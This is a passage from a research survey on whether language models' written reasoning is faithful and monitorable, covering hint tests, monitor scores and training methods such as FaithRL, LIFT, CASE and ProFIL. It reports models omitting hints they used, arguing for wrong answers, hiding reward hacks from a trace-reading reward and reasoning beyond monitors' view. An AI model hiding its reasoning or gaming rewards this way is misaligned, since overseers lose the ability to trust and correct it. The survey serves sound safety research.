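### Unsupported steps in small models

Similar problems arise when a model answers questions about a passage of text. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models while developing FaithRL, a method that rewards supported steps. They call a statement faithful if the passage supports it, which is a form of step correctness. They do not use the word to mean that the statement reflects what produced the answer.

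Nie and colleagues looked most closely at DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. On questions about news articles, the passage supported 67% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences. Even when the answer was right, 21% of the sentences in the trace were unsupported, compared with 41% when it was wrong. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only right answers. The share of supported answers rose during training while the share of fully supported traces fell.

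This is direct evidence that answer-only rewards can make steps worse, but it comes from one model and one dataset, with another model as the judge. The measure also depends on trace length. If each sentence has an 87% chance of being supported, a trace of 20 sentences is fully supported only 6% of the time, and a trace of 40 sentences 0.4% of the time. If GRPO made the traces longer, the share of fully supported traces could have fallen without any sentence becoming less reliable. Another small model did generate about eight times as many tokens with answer-only training as with FaithRL.

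Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on false statements in traces with right answers, and the model that had produced the traces got 59% of these questions wrong. They kept the most damaging of five questions each time, so 59% is not a typical error rate, but the result shows that a wrong step can reveal a misunderstanding even when the final answer is right.

Rewarding only the final answer can also leave fewer steps to check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues removed the final answer from each trace and had GPT-4o mini infer it, once with the question and once without. They counted the trace as sufficient if both attempts gave the same result. After RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces were sufficient less often on 17 of them. For example, on a task about manipulating grids of numbers, its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate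 results, so they contained few errors only because they made few claims.

### Testing whether a step overreaches

None of these checks detects an overreaching step directly, because they ask whether a step is true or useful and not whether the model could reliably have worked it out. A developer with access to the model can test this by resampling:

1. Cut the trace just before the step in question.
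2. Have the same model write the next step many times, with its usual sampling settings.
3. Count how often it reaches the same result, ignoring differences in wording.

Repeated continuation starts after the step and tests whether the model can get from there to the answer. Resampling starts before the step and tests whether the model can get to the step. The result is most useful together with a separate check of whether the step is right:

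| | Right step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches it often | within the model's ability | a systematic error |
| The model reaches it rarely | a lucky or copied leap | an occasional slip |

In the harder version of the apples problem, ChatGPT's immediate answer was 5 instead of 7. Suppose a trace for this problem opens with "each apple costs 7 dollars". If the model writes 7 in only two of 20 fresh attempts at that sentence, the step overreaches, even though it is true. If the trace first works out what the apples cost in total, the same model might write 7 every time, and the same sentence would no longer overreach.

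The model may also choose a different but equally good next step, which would make a reasonable step look out of reach. Supplying the start of the sentence, here "each apple costs", avoids this. Even if none of 20 attempts reaches the step, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, and it takes about 60 straight failures to bring that limit below 5%.

A second round, in which the model may write some working before the result, can show what is missing. If its success rate rises from 10% in one step to 80% with working, the trace skipped work that the model can do. If the rate doesn't rise, the model probably lacks a fact or a method.

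Published experiments come close to this test but don't quite perform it. Nie and colleagues cut traces before an unsupported sentence and had the model continue. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% of the new continuations contained unsupported statements, compared with 88% of the originals, which means that many of the errors were more habitual than accidental. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet start over on problems where its solutions had confirmed shortcuts, and 17 of the 26 new solutions also contained shortcuts. Only 5 of those 17 had the right answer, which suggests that the original shortcuts had led to right answers partly by luck.

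Resampling is misleading when the model remembers the answer, because the model will jump to it every time and the step will look well within its ability. Changing the numbers in the problem should expose this. If the model reaches the step in 19 of 20 attempts with the original numbers but in only 2 of 20 with new ones of similar difficulty, it was recalling the result rather than working it out.

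## Checking whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that has memorized the answer to a math problem about the price of an apple can write 2 × 2 = 4, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 / 3 = 3 before giving that answer. The steps are correct, but the answer may not depend on them. To find out whether it does, researchers change the written steps or the prompt and see how this affects the answer.

### Learning the trace and the answer separately

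SFT can teach a model to write good traces without teaching it to use them. For a trace $c$ followed by an answer $a$, the loss has two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

Lowering the first part of the loss makes the trace more likely, and lowering the second makes the answer more likely given the problem and the trace. The model can get the answer from the trace or use a shortcut from the problem. When the training traces are correct, both routes give the same answer on every example, so the loss does not favour using the trace. The answers differ only when the trace contains a mistake, and in SFT the model never continues from its own mistakes.

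In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in small transformers they trained from scratch. The networks learned single facts about 1,000 invented entities, and comparisons among 900 of them. A typical question is who is tallest out of Alice, Bob and Chloe. The trace lists their heights, 65, 72 and 68, and the answer is Bob. The test questions used only the other 100 entities, so the networks had to apply the procedure to facts they had never compared.

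The researchers recorded how often the answer was right, and how often both the answer and the whole trace were right. They call the difference the unfaithfulness gap. If 70% of attempts have the right answer but only 45% also have a correct trace, the gap is 25 percentage points, meaning that a quarter of attempts reach the right answer after a wrong trace.

The gap was near zero at the start of training because the networks got almost nothing right. It then widened, and closed again late in training. When the questions had more entities to compare, the gap grew larger and took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the networks found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the written procedure, and they warn against training for only one pass through the data.

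The gap is a rough measure of faithfulness. A network that writes 66 instead of 65 for Alice's height has a wrong trace, but Bob is still the tallest, so it could have read the right answer off that trace. Partial credit for answers widens the gap further in a second task, sorting. A gap of zero doesn't prove faithfulness either. A network that always wrote a right trace and a right answer would have a gap of zero even if it never used the trace to get the answer.

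Their comparison with networks trained to answer directly is more informative. On comparisons among three entities, the direct networks got 91% right and the networks with traces got 96%. On a task that required following two relations in a row, such as from a person to an employer and then to the city of its headquarters, the direct networks scored 0% and the networks with traces scored 100%. The same training method therefore produced traces that were nearly dispensable on one task and apparently essential on another. However, these were 12-layer networks trained only on invented facts, and a large pretrained model has many more shortcuts, including remembered answers.

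### Steps that have stopped mattering

RLVR can leave unused steps in a trace because it reinforces a successful attempt as a whole. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares these steps to organs that have lost their function but that evolution has not removed.

Its main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, attempts that cite the applicant's nationality as a reason are more likely to end in the rewarded decision, so such sentences become more common. Later the model learns to use the nationality directly from the application in the forward pass that produces its decision, so writing it down no longer earns extra reward.

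In Yao and colleagues' formula, the expected push on a sentence is its probability times the difference between the success rate of attempts that include it and the overall success rate. If 30% of attempts mention nationality, and 60% of these succeed compared with 40% of the others, the overall success rate is 46%. The expected push is then 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.46), or about +0.04. Once 95% of attempts succeed with or without the sentence, the push is zero. The sentence then stays about as common as it has become, because nothing in the reward makes the model drop it. A remark that never affected success, such as one about the applicant's degree, gets no expected push at any stage.

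Training can also remove the real reason from the trace. In one version of the experiment, the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income. Traces that mention income normally count a high income in the applicant's favour, which leads to the wrong decision. Traces that leave income out or play it down lead to the right decision more often. The model therefore learns to use income while mentioning it less. Across several hidden rules, training increased mentions of the relevant attribute if they had correlated with right decisions before training, and reduced them if they had correlated with wrong ones.

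One reader of the essay objected that most of its evidence came from models in unfamiliar situations, or from training that also penalised the content of the trace. The reader expected a length penalty to remove most useless text, and the essay's author agreed that it probably would. Unused steps are therefore most likely in models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the reader said was trained without a length penalty.

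### Three tests and what they miss

Researchers mainly use three kinds of test, which the apples problem can illustrate.

| Test | Change | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | stop the trace after 2 × 2 = 4 and demand the price | the answer is wrong more often |
| Inserted error | replace 13 − 4 = 9 with 13 − 4 = 6 and let the model finish | the answer becomes 2 |
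| Planted hint | add to the prompt that a professor thinks the answer is 5 | a model that switches to 5 mentions the professor |

After training, the loan model's decisions followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. For the essay, Andy Arditi then tested truncation by making the model give its decision immediately, without a trace. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. The essay concludes that the model can do without its trace most of the time.

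That reading is generous, because there are only two possible decisions. If the rule approves half the applications, guessing gets 50%. A model that can determine the decision for a share $s$ of the applications and guesses the rest scores $s + (1-s)/2$, so the two results correspond to determining 47% and 63% of the decisions. The trace may have mattered for the rest. The essay instead attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. Truncation can't rule this out, because the model had always written a trace in training.

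Truncation can also understate how much a model uses its written steps. If the answer stays the same without the later steps, those steps were not necessary, but the model may still use them when they are there, just as a person who knows that 9 / 3 is 3 can still read it off the page.

Inserting an error tests more directly whether the model uses the written steps, but the result can be ambiguous. If the model reads 13 − 4 = 6 and answers 2, it used the false step. If it writes "wait, that should be 9" and answers 3, it read the step and corrected it. If it answers 3 without comment, it may have ignored the trace or corrected the error silently. Reasoning models have learned to look for mistakes, so this test can understate how much they depend on their traces.

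Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use a version of the test that changes only the end of the trace, for example by swapping its conclusion, and check whether the final answer changes to match. A model that passes has used the last lines of the trace, but it may not have used the argument before them. For three of the five test sets, a stronger model wrote the traces, so the result also depends on how a model treats text it did not write.

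The hint test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. In April 2025 Anthropic reported results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions. Its researchers added an answer to the prompt, for instance as a Stanford professor's opinion or in invented metadata. They then counted how often the trace mentioned the hint when the model had used it. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included answers supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

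The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. A model that has taken its answer from a hint still has to write something before the answer, and it often writes an argument for that answer. STaR's rationalization produces training text in the same way.

A trace that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete, but its written steps may still have contributed to the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might decide between two options that the model had worked out in those steps. A trace that does mention the hint may still contain other steps that are unfaithful. The test also requires models that use the hints, so Xiong and colleagues left out any case in which hints changed fewer than 5% of the answers.

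Anthropic adds that its questions were easy enough to answer without written steps, and that tests do not normally include hints. On tasks that require written steps, a model might be unable to leave out its actual reasoning.

### A score for what a reader can detect

Counting mentions can reward a model for the wrong thing. If every trace mentioned the professor, including traces from attempts in which the hint made no difference, the admission rate would be perfect and a reader would learn nothing. Newer studies therefore have a second model, the monitor, read each trace and decide whether the hint influenced the answer. They combine two rates:

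$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

The true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. If the monitor flags 70% of the influenced answers and doesn't flag 90% of the others, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of its rates is 0. Flagging answers by coin toss scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if hints influence only 5% of the answers, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

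This score measures what researchers call monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect something about a model's behaviour from what it writes or does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for it, and Xiong and colleagues took their main score from that paper. Monitorability is a more practical goal than faithfulness, because a trace can reveal a hint without describing the rest of the computation. But the score depends on the monitor as well as the trace, and a better monitor might detect influences that a weaker one misses.

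### What reinforcement learning changes

Anthropic's researchers expected reinforcement learning to make traces more faithful. They thought hard problems would force a model to rely on its trace, and that such a model would also mention the hints it used. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct outcomes.

At first the model mentioned hints more often, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The improvement soon levelled off, and even with much more training the rates never rose above 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a harder science test. Both rates must therefore have started below 20%, so even the early gain was a modest number of percentage points.

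*Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains the plateau by the same process as in the loan example. Explicit reasoning goes with higher rewards until the model can do the same work in a single pass, and after that training no longer reinforces it. That may be right, but the test questions suggest a simpler explanation. A model can copy the answer from a hint without any working, even if it has learned to rely on its trace for hard mathematics. Training on hard problems might therefore make the trace more important for those problems but have little effect on the hint test.

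In a second experiment, the model could earn its reward in training without working through the problem. Anthropic's researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers, which it learned to do on more than 99% of the prompts. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model had no incentive to say that it had used the hint. In most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. In one illustration, a hint leads a model to claim that fish increases the risk of cancer, and the model argues for this at length in its written steps.

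Xiong and colleagues tracked monitorability over 800 steps of GRPO training on several kinds of problem. One kind was instruction following, where the answer must satisfy stated constraints. They started from Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The table shows changes in g-mean squared, averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

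| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, as in Anthropic's experiment, although taking the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps somewhat overstates the early gain. The kind of problem mattered a lot. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and considerably on code. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring a higher score. The small model trained only on instruction following became easier to monitor while its performance on other tasks dropped.

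Other training choices also affected the results, at least for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Raising the maximum length of an attempt from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens made the model slightly more accurate but cut its average g-mean squared from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was 0.39 after training on problems the model solved in at least half of 16 attempts, and 0.21 after training on those it solved in half or fewer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that hard problems provide too few rewards to make the model's reasoning consistent. The score tended to be higher when a model's answers varied less.

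### Does a higher score mean that the model uses its trace?

The score could rise because the model relies more on its trace, or because it relies more on the prompt, which contains the hint. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions in the text, from the answer's tokens to the trace and to the prompt, averaged over the whole network. In checkpoints with higher monitorability, both the trace and the answer had higher attention weights on the prompt, and the answer's weight on the trace tended to be lower.

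On this evidence, training made the models better at reporting what was in the prompt but no more dependent on their own reasoning. Such a model could score highly by writing a plausible account of its reasoning, even if it reached the answer another way.

Their test with swapped conclusions suggests the opposite. In Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints with higher g-mean squared were usually the ones whose answers followed the altered trace. In the smaller model, the two measures agreed on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere. So at least for Qwen3-4B, a higher score seems to go with greater use of the trace, or of its last lines.

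Neither result is decisive. Average attention is weak evidence of whether a model uses the written steps, because a single part of the network can pass on a conclusion while hundreds of others attend to other text. The correlations all compare checkpoints from a small number of training runs, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. A stronger experiment would alter intermediate steps in the models' own traces at each checkpoint and test whether the effect on the answer grows.

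### Imitating traces before reinforcement learning

Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long traces by imitation, so their experiment can't show what that imitation contributed. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the imitation stage in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they investigated when RLVR still works with very few problems, mostly wrong reference answers, or no reference answers.

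When trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 training steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Qwen improved more on new problems, gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500 by that stage, compared with Llama's 10.8. Llama seems to have memorised the eight answers. A model that has done this can earn the reward whatever reasoning it writes, and many of Llama's traces did not support the answers that followed them.

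The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of the base version of the same Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems. One copy learned from full reasoning traces and the other from only the final worked solutions. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the copy trained on traces wrote supporting steps more often. It also improved on new problems in some settings where the other copy did not. Both effects were strongest when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

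Rahman and colleagues call this an improvement in faithfulness, but they mean a different property from the one the hint and error tests measure. A language-model judge checked whether the steps in each attempt were sufficient to justify the answer and consistent with it, which is closer to step correctness. A model that remembers an answer and then writes a perfect derivation would pass. The result does make memorisation a less likely explanation for the model's right answers, because its accuracy on new problems also rose.

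Their comparison is also between two kinds of imitation. None of these four studies compares imitation with reinforcement learning directly:

| Study | Starting point | What varies | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengmei and colleagues | untrained networks | amount of imitation | right answers after wrong traces |
| Anthropic | an earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet | amount of reinforcement learning | mentions of a hint |
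| Xiong and colleagues | models that had imitated long traces | problems and length in reinforcement learning | g-mean squared and swapped conclusions |
| Rahman and colleagues | a base model, with or without extra pretraining | imitation with or without traces, before reinforcement learning | a judge's view of whether the steps support the answer |

To compare the methods directly, researchers would train three copies of one base model on the same problems, one by imitation, one by RLVR and one by both, and then insert errors into each copy's own traces to test how much its answers depend on them. They would need to compare the copies at equal accuracy, because a copy might depend less on its trace only because it had got better at solving the problems in a single pass.

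### Harder problems and newer models

Hint tests give worse results on harder questions. Anthropic found that models mentioned the hint less often on these questions. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on GPQA than on easier science questions, and on large Zebra puzzles than on small ones. Yet a proof about sequential tasks by He and colleagues and a test with two relations by Pengmei and colleagues both suggest that written steps should matter most when a problem is hard.

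The two findings are compatible because a hint changes the task. When a question is beyond the model's ability, the model may be able to answer confidently only by using the hint, and copying it takes no reasoning. Without a hint, a model facing a calculation too deep for one pass has to write the steps down or guess. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that traces were easier to monitor when the task required multi-step computation.

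This also suggests that RLVR should make a model rely more on its trace when the written steps are right more often than a shortcut. Suppose that on easy problems the steps lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the shortcut 97% of the time, independently of each other. Only the shortcut is right on 9.7% of attempts and only the steps are right on 2.7%, so when the two disagree, ignoring the trace usually earns the reward. On hard problems, the steps might be right 70% of the time and the shortcut 20%. Only the steps are then right on 56% of attempts and only the shortcut on 6%, so training should favour following the trace. To test this, researchers could insert errors into the model's traces before and after RLVR, on problems sorted by how often the model solves them without steps.

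Models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written working, and it solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models would have needed written steps to solve a 20-minute problem, but Astra may not need them, even when it writes them carefully.

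OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how training contributes to such changes. It tracks how well a model reasons without a written trace and how well it can control what it writes in one. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a trace, as do models with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its trace. More control makes it easier for the model to write a trace that fits a requirement instead of one that reflects its computation.

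This finding is a warning about both training methods. It bears on distillation only indirectly, because model-generated data includes more than teachers' traces, but it gives no reason to expect imitation to be safer. OpenAI calls the two quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it still expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release. In the Security Institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they find that many of the properties that make a model monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Tests of finished models can show such a trend but can't separate the effects of imitation, reinforcement learning and scale.

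Rewarding the trace itself has a clearer effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward process could see the trace. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) that the model left unmentioned in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions increased by a relative 26%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the trace, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. These were only two small runs, but they provide a kind of direct evidence that is still missing for imitation and reinforcement learning.

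## Training for sound and faithful steps

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the steps. If a solution to the apples problem skips steps, as in (13 − 2 × 2) / 3 = 3, a developer can write out the missing work. If it contains a false step, such as 2 × 2 = 5, training has to penalise that step even when the final answer is right. If the steps are correct but the model's answer doesn't depend on them, training has to make it do so.

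### Repairing solutions before imitation

An overreaching step is simplest to fix in the training text. A developer can fill in the missing steps, as CoT-Bridge does, or reword the expert's solution as the student model would write it. Filling in steps raised accuracy, and Ren, Wu and Liu got good results with a related method, having GPT-4 correct the student model's own answers.

Neither experiment measured whether the student could now carry out each step. A developer could check this by adding the resampling test:

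1. The student solves the problem in its own words with the expert's solution in its prompt.
2. A program removes the expert's solution and resamples each step of the student's version 20 times.
3. If the student rarely reaches a step, a stronger model splits it into smaller ones. If that doesn't help, the problem leaves the training set.

The second stage is necessary because a student that can see the solution may state its conclusions without deriving them, as GPT-J sometimes did in STaR's rationalization. The test requires 400 short continuations for a 20-step solution, so it would suit a dataset as small as s1K better than one as large as OpenThoughts3. On-policy distillation avoids much of the problem because the student writes every step itself.

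### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

FaithRL, which Nie and colleagues developed for questions about a passage of text, rewards each sentence of the trace separately when the answer is right. The answer gets +1, and a small checking model compares each sentence with the passage. Supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole attempt gets −1.

The checking model also determines where to sample again. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the model being trained goes back to just before that sentence and writes a new continuation. The two attempts share a beginning, so any difference in reward must come from their endings. If the old attempt earns $R$ and the new one $R'$, the shared beginning gets their average, the new ending gets an extra $(R'-R)/2$, and the old ending gets $-(R'-R)/2$. For example, if $R = 0.2$ and $R' = 1$, the beginning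 gets 0.6, the new ending an extra 0.4, and the old ending $-0.4$.

A reward for every supported sentence encourages padding. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones score −1, a ten-sentence trace with two unsupported sentences averages 0.6. Adding ten sentences that restate the passage raises the average to 0.8 without fixing the unsupported ones. Nie and colleagues found that their models wrote steps that were correct but added no information. They therefore compare each sentence with the most similar earlier sentence. If the two are nearly the same, the reward drops by 0.2 for each time the trace has repeated the earlier sentence, so the fifth repetition earns nothing. A second penalty discourages repeated runs of words.

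The table shows results for DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five sets of questions. The answer score measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Training | Answers supported by the passage | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, rewarding answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for restating | 77.9% | 61.1 |
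| FaithRL without the penalty for repeated words | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

GRPO lowered the answer score even though it rewarded right answers, so this baseline probably ran badly, perhaps because long traces hit the 2,048-token limit. With Qwen3-1.7B, the largest model trained, FaithRL beat GRPO by only 3.8 points. The last row is more informative because it shows that, without resampling, the step rewards barely changed the share of supported answers.

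The traces also improved. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in its traces fell from 21% to 7.5%. A different, larger model judged the sentences, so the gain is not limited to passing the checker used in training.

Besides padding, a model can exploit a step reward by learning which false statements the checker accepts, or by writing statements too vague to be wrong. This is harder to prevent in mathematics than in reading questions because there is no passage to compare the steps with. Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels, but a step reward based on it would fail to penalize many wrong steps on very hard problems.

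### Making imitated steps affect the answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model the trace and the answer separately. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, choose training text in which the steps demonstrably matter:

1. The model writes a trace $r$ and an answer $a$ to a problem $x$.
2. A program replaces step $i$ with an irrelevant fact on a related subject, reworded to fit the style.
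3. The model continues from there, which gives an altered trace $r^{(i)}$.
4. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer,

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x, r) - \log p(a \mid x, r^{(i)}).$$

A score of 0 means the change made no difference, and a score of 3 means it made the answer about 20 times less likely. One test question asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast dance music, at a funeral. The original Qwen3-4B wrote four sensible steps that all scored 0. After LIFT, it wrote three steps that each scored about 3.

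Swaroop and colleagues keep altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model has usually ignored or corrected the false fact, and above it the text is usually incoherent. They train the model on the text after the false fact, not on the fact itself, and give more weight to traces with higher scores. To protect accuracy, they attach the correct answer to the higher-scoring traces.

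| Model | GSM8K, mean score | GSM8K, accuracy | StrategyQA, mean score | StrategyQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

(StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.)

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point drop on GSM8K is hard to dismiss. The figures before each arrow come from models fine-tuned on answers alone. That training may have weakened the link between trace and answer, which would make LIFT's effect look larger than it is.

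The scores also rose for every model and dataset on two tests that LIFT does not train on. One alters a step but keeps the later steps fixed, and the other cuts the trace short.

The method attaches the correct answer to a trace with a false fact in it, even though the answer does not follow from that trace. This teaches the model to disregard its steps to some extent. When the researchers gave the answers no weight in training, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was 39%. The selection also leaves out most cases in which the model noticed the false fact and recovered. LIFT could therefore make a model more easily misled by its own mistakes, and Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often the trained models correct real ones.

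Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine altered traces with a change in what the model can read when it answers. They start with ordinary solutions and add three altered versions of each:

- the same question, with a trace that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer;
- the question with a misleading hint, followed by the original trace and answer;
- the original trace and answer without the question.

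For the apples problem, the first version could be 2 × 2 = 5, 13 − 5 = 8 and 8 / 3 = 2.67, with 2.67 as the answer. In all three versions the loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to answer 2.67 after the bad arithmetic, but not to write bad arithmetic itself.

After training, the model reads the question and writes its trace as usual. When it starts the answer, a mask blocks attention to the question, so the model has to answer from the trace. In multiple-choice tests, the options stay visible.

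The table shows the two parts separately for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The faithfulness score combines four tests and runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 0.297 |
| Training on altered text only | 88.8% | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 0.630 |
| Both | 86.8% | 0.650 |

Nearly all the gain in faithfulness came from the mask, which needs no training. The training mainly made up for the accuracy lost by applying the mask.

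Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four datasets, CASE had the best faithfulness score in all twelve comparisons, with an average accuracy of about 75%. But the tests favour CASE because its mask hides the question when the model answers. One test replaces the trace with dots and checks whether the answer changes, which it probably will if the question is hidden too. Another changes the question and keeps the trace, which should hardly affect the answer if the question is hidden. On StrategyQA, the mask had to leave the statement being judged visible, and Llama did worse on the second test than before (its answer changed 48% of the time, up from 38%).

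The mask also blocks only the direct path from the question to the answer. The network had access to the question when it computed its internal states for the trace, so those states could carry an answer that the trace's words do not contain.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

When reinforcement learning produces traces that leave out a hint, a developer can turn the hint test into a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in four steps:

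1. The model answers a question with a hint in the prompt, and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to say how the hint affected it. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the traces that pass more likely and those that fail less likely.

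Mentioning the hint every time does not work, because the simulator will then predict a change of answer where there was none.

One question was whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which the writer's husband had been saving. The prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no and gave its own reasons. Training made its deference to the user visible but did not reduce it. The model now argued that the act was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

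On four datasets, this model's g-mean (the square root of the earlier g-mean² score) rose by 31 to 48 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor caught 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, and false alarms stayed below 3%. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than those in the LIFT and CASE experiments.

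They compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight traces per question and rewrote none. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours and reinforcement learning took more than ten, so they call rewriting five times as efficient. On six kinds of hint that the model had not seen in training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. If a model seldom admits using a hint, reinforcement learning has few good examples to reward, and rewriting supplies them directly.

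The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. For these changes, rewriting succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time, and training made the simulator only about two points more accurate. On two of four datasets, even this gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence, with little sign of a general ability to describe its own reasoning.

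### Removing text after the answer is settled

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) address "reasoning theater", the steps a model writes after it could already have given the answer. They stop a trace after each step, make the model answer, and label every step after the first correct answer as theater. They then use these labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input.

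ProFIL adds the probe to GRPO. A frozen copy of the original model processes each attempt, and the probe scores the copy's activity. If the average score is too high, the attempt gets no reward and has no direct effect on the update. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and the probe flags two of those four. The other two correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 instead of +1, and the flagged ones get 0. Training therefore stops reinforcing theater without punishing it.

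The reported reductions in flagged solutions range from 11% to 100%, but the 100% is from GSM8K, where the count fell from three out of 500 to zero. The clearest result is on the programming set LiveCodeBench, where the flagged share fell from 26.7% to 7.6%.

Parekh and Goyal used the same probe for filtering and measurement, so they also brought in other judges. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of ProFIL's programming traces as fully faithful, compared with 49% for ordinary GRPO. Another judge compared traces side by side and found the GRPO trace more padded in 57% of the programming pairs, a much weaker preference than one would expect from the probe's figures. In the other three domains, the figure was 58% to 72%.

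They also tried a length penalty, which shortened the traces on LiveCodeBench, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%. One reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* had expected a length penalty to remove most useless text, but it can remove useful steps as easily as useless ones.

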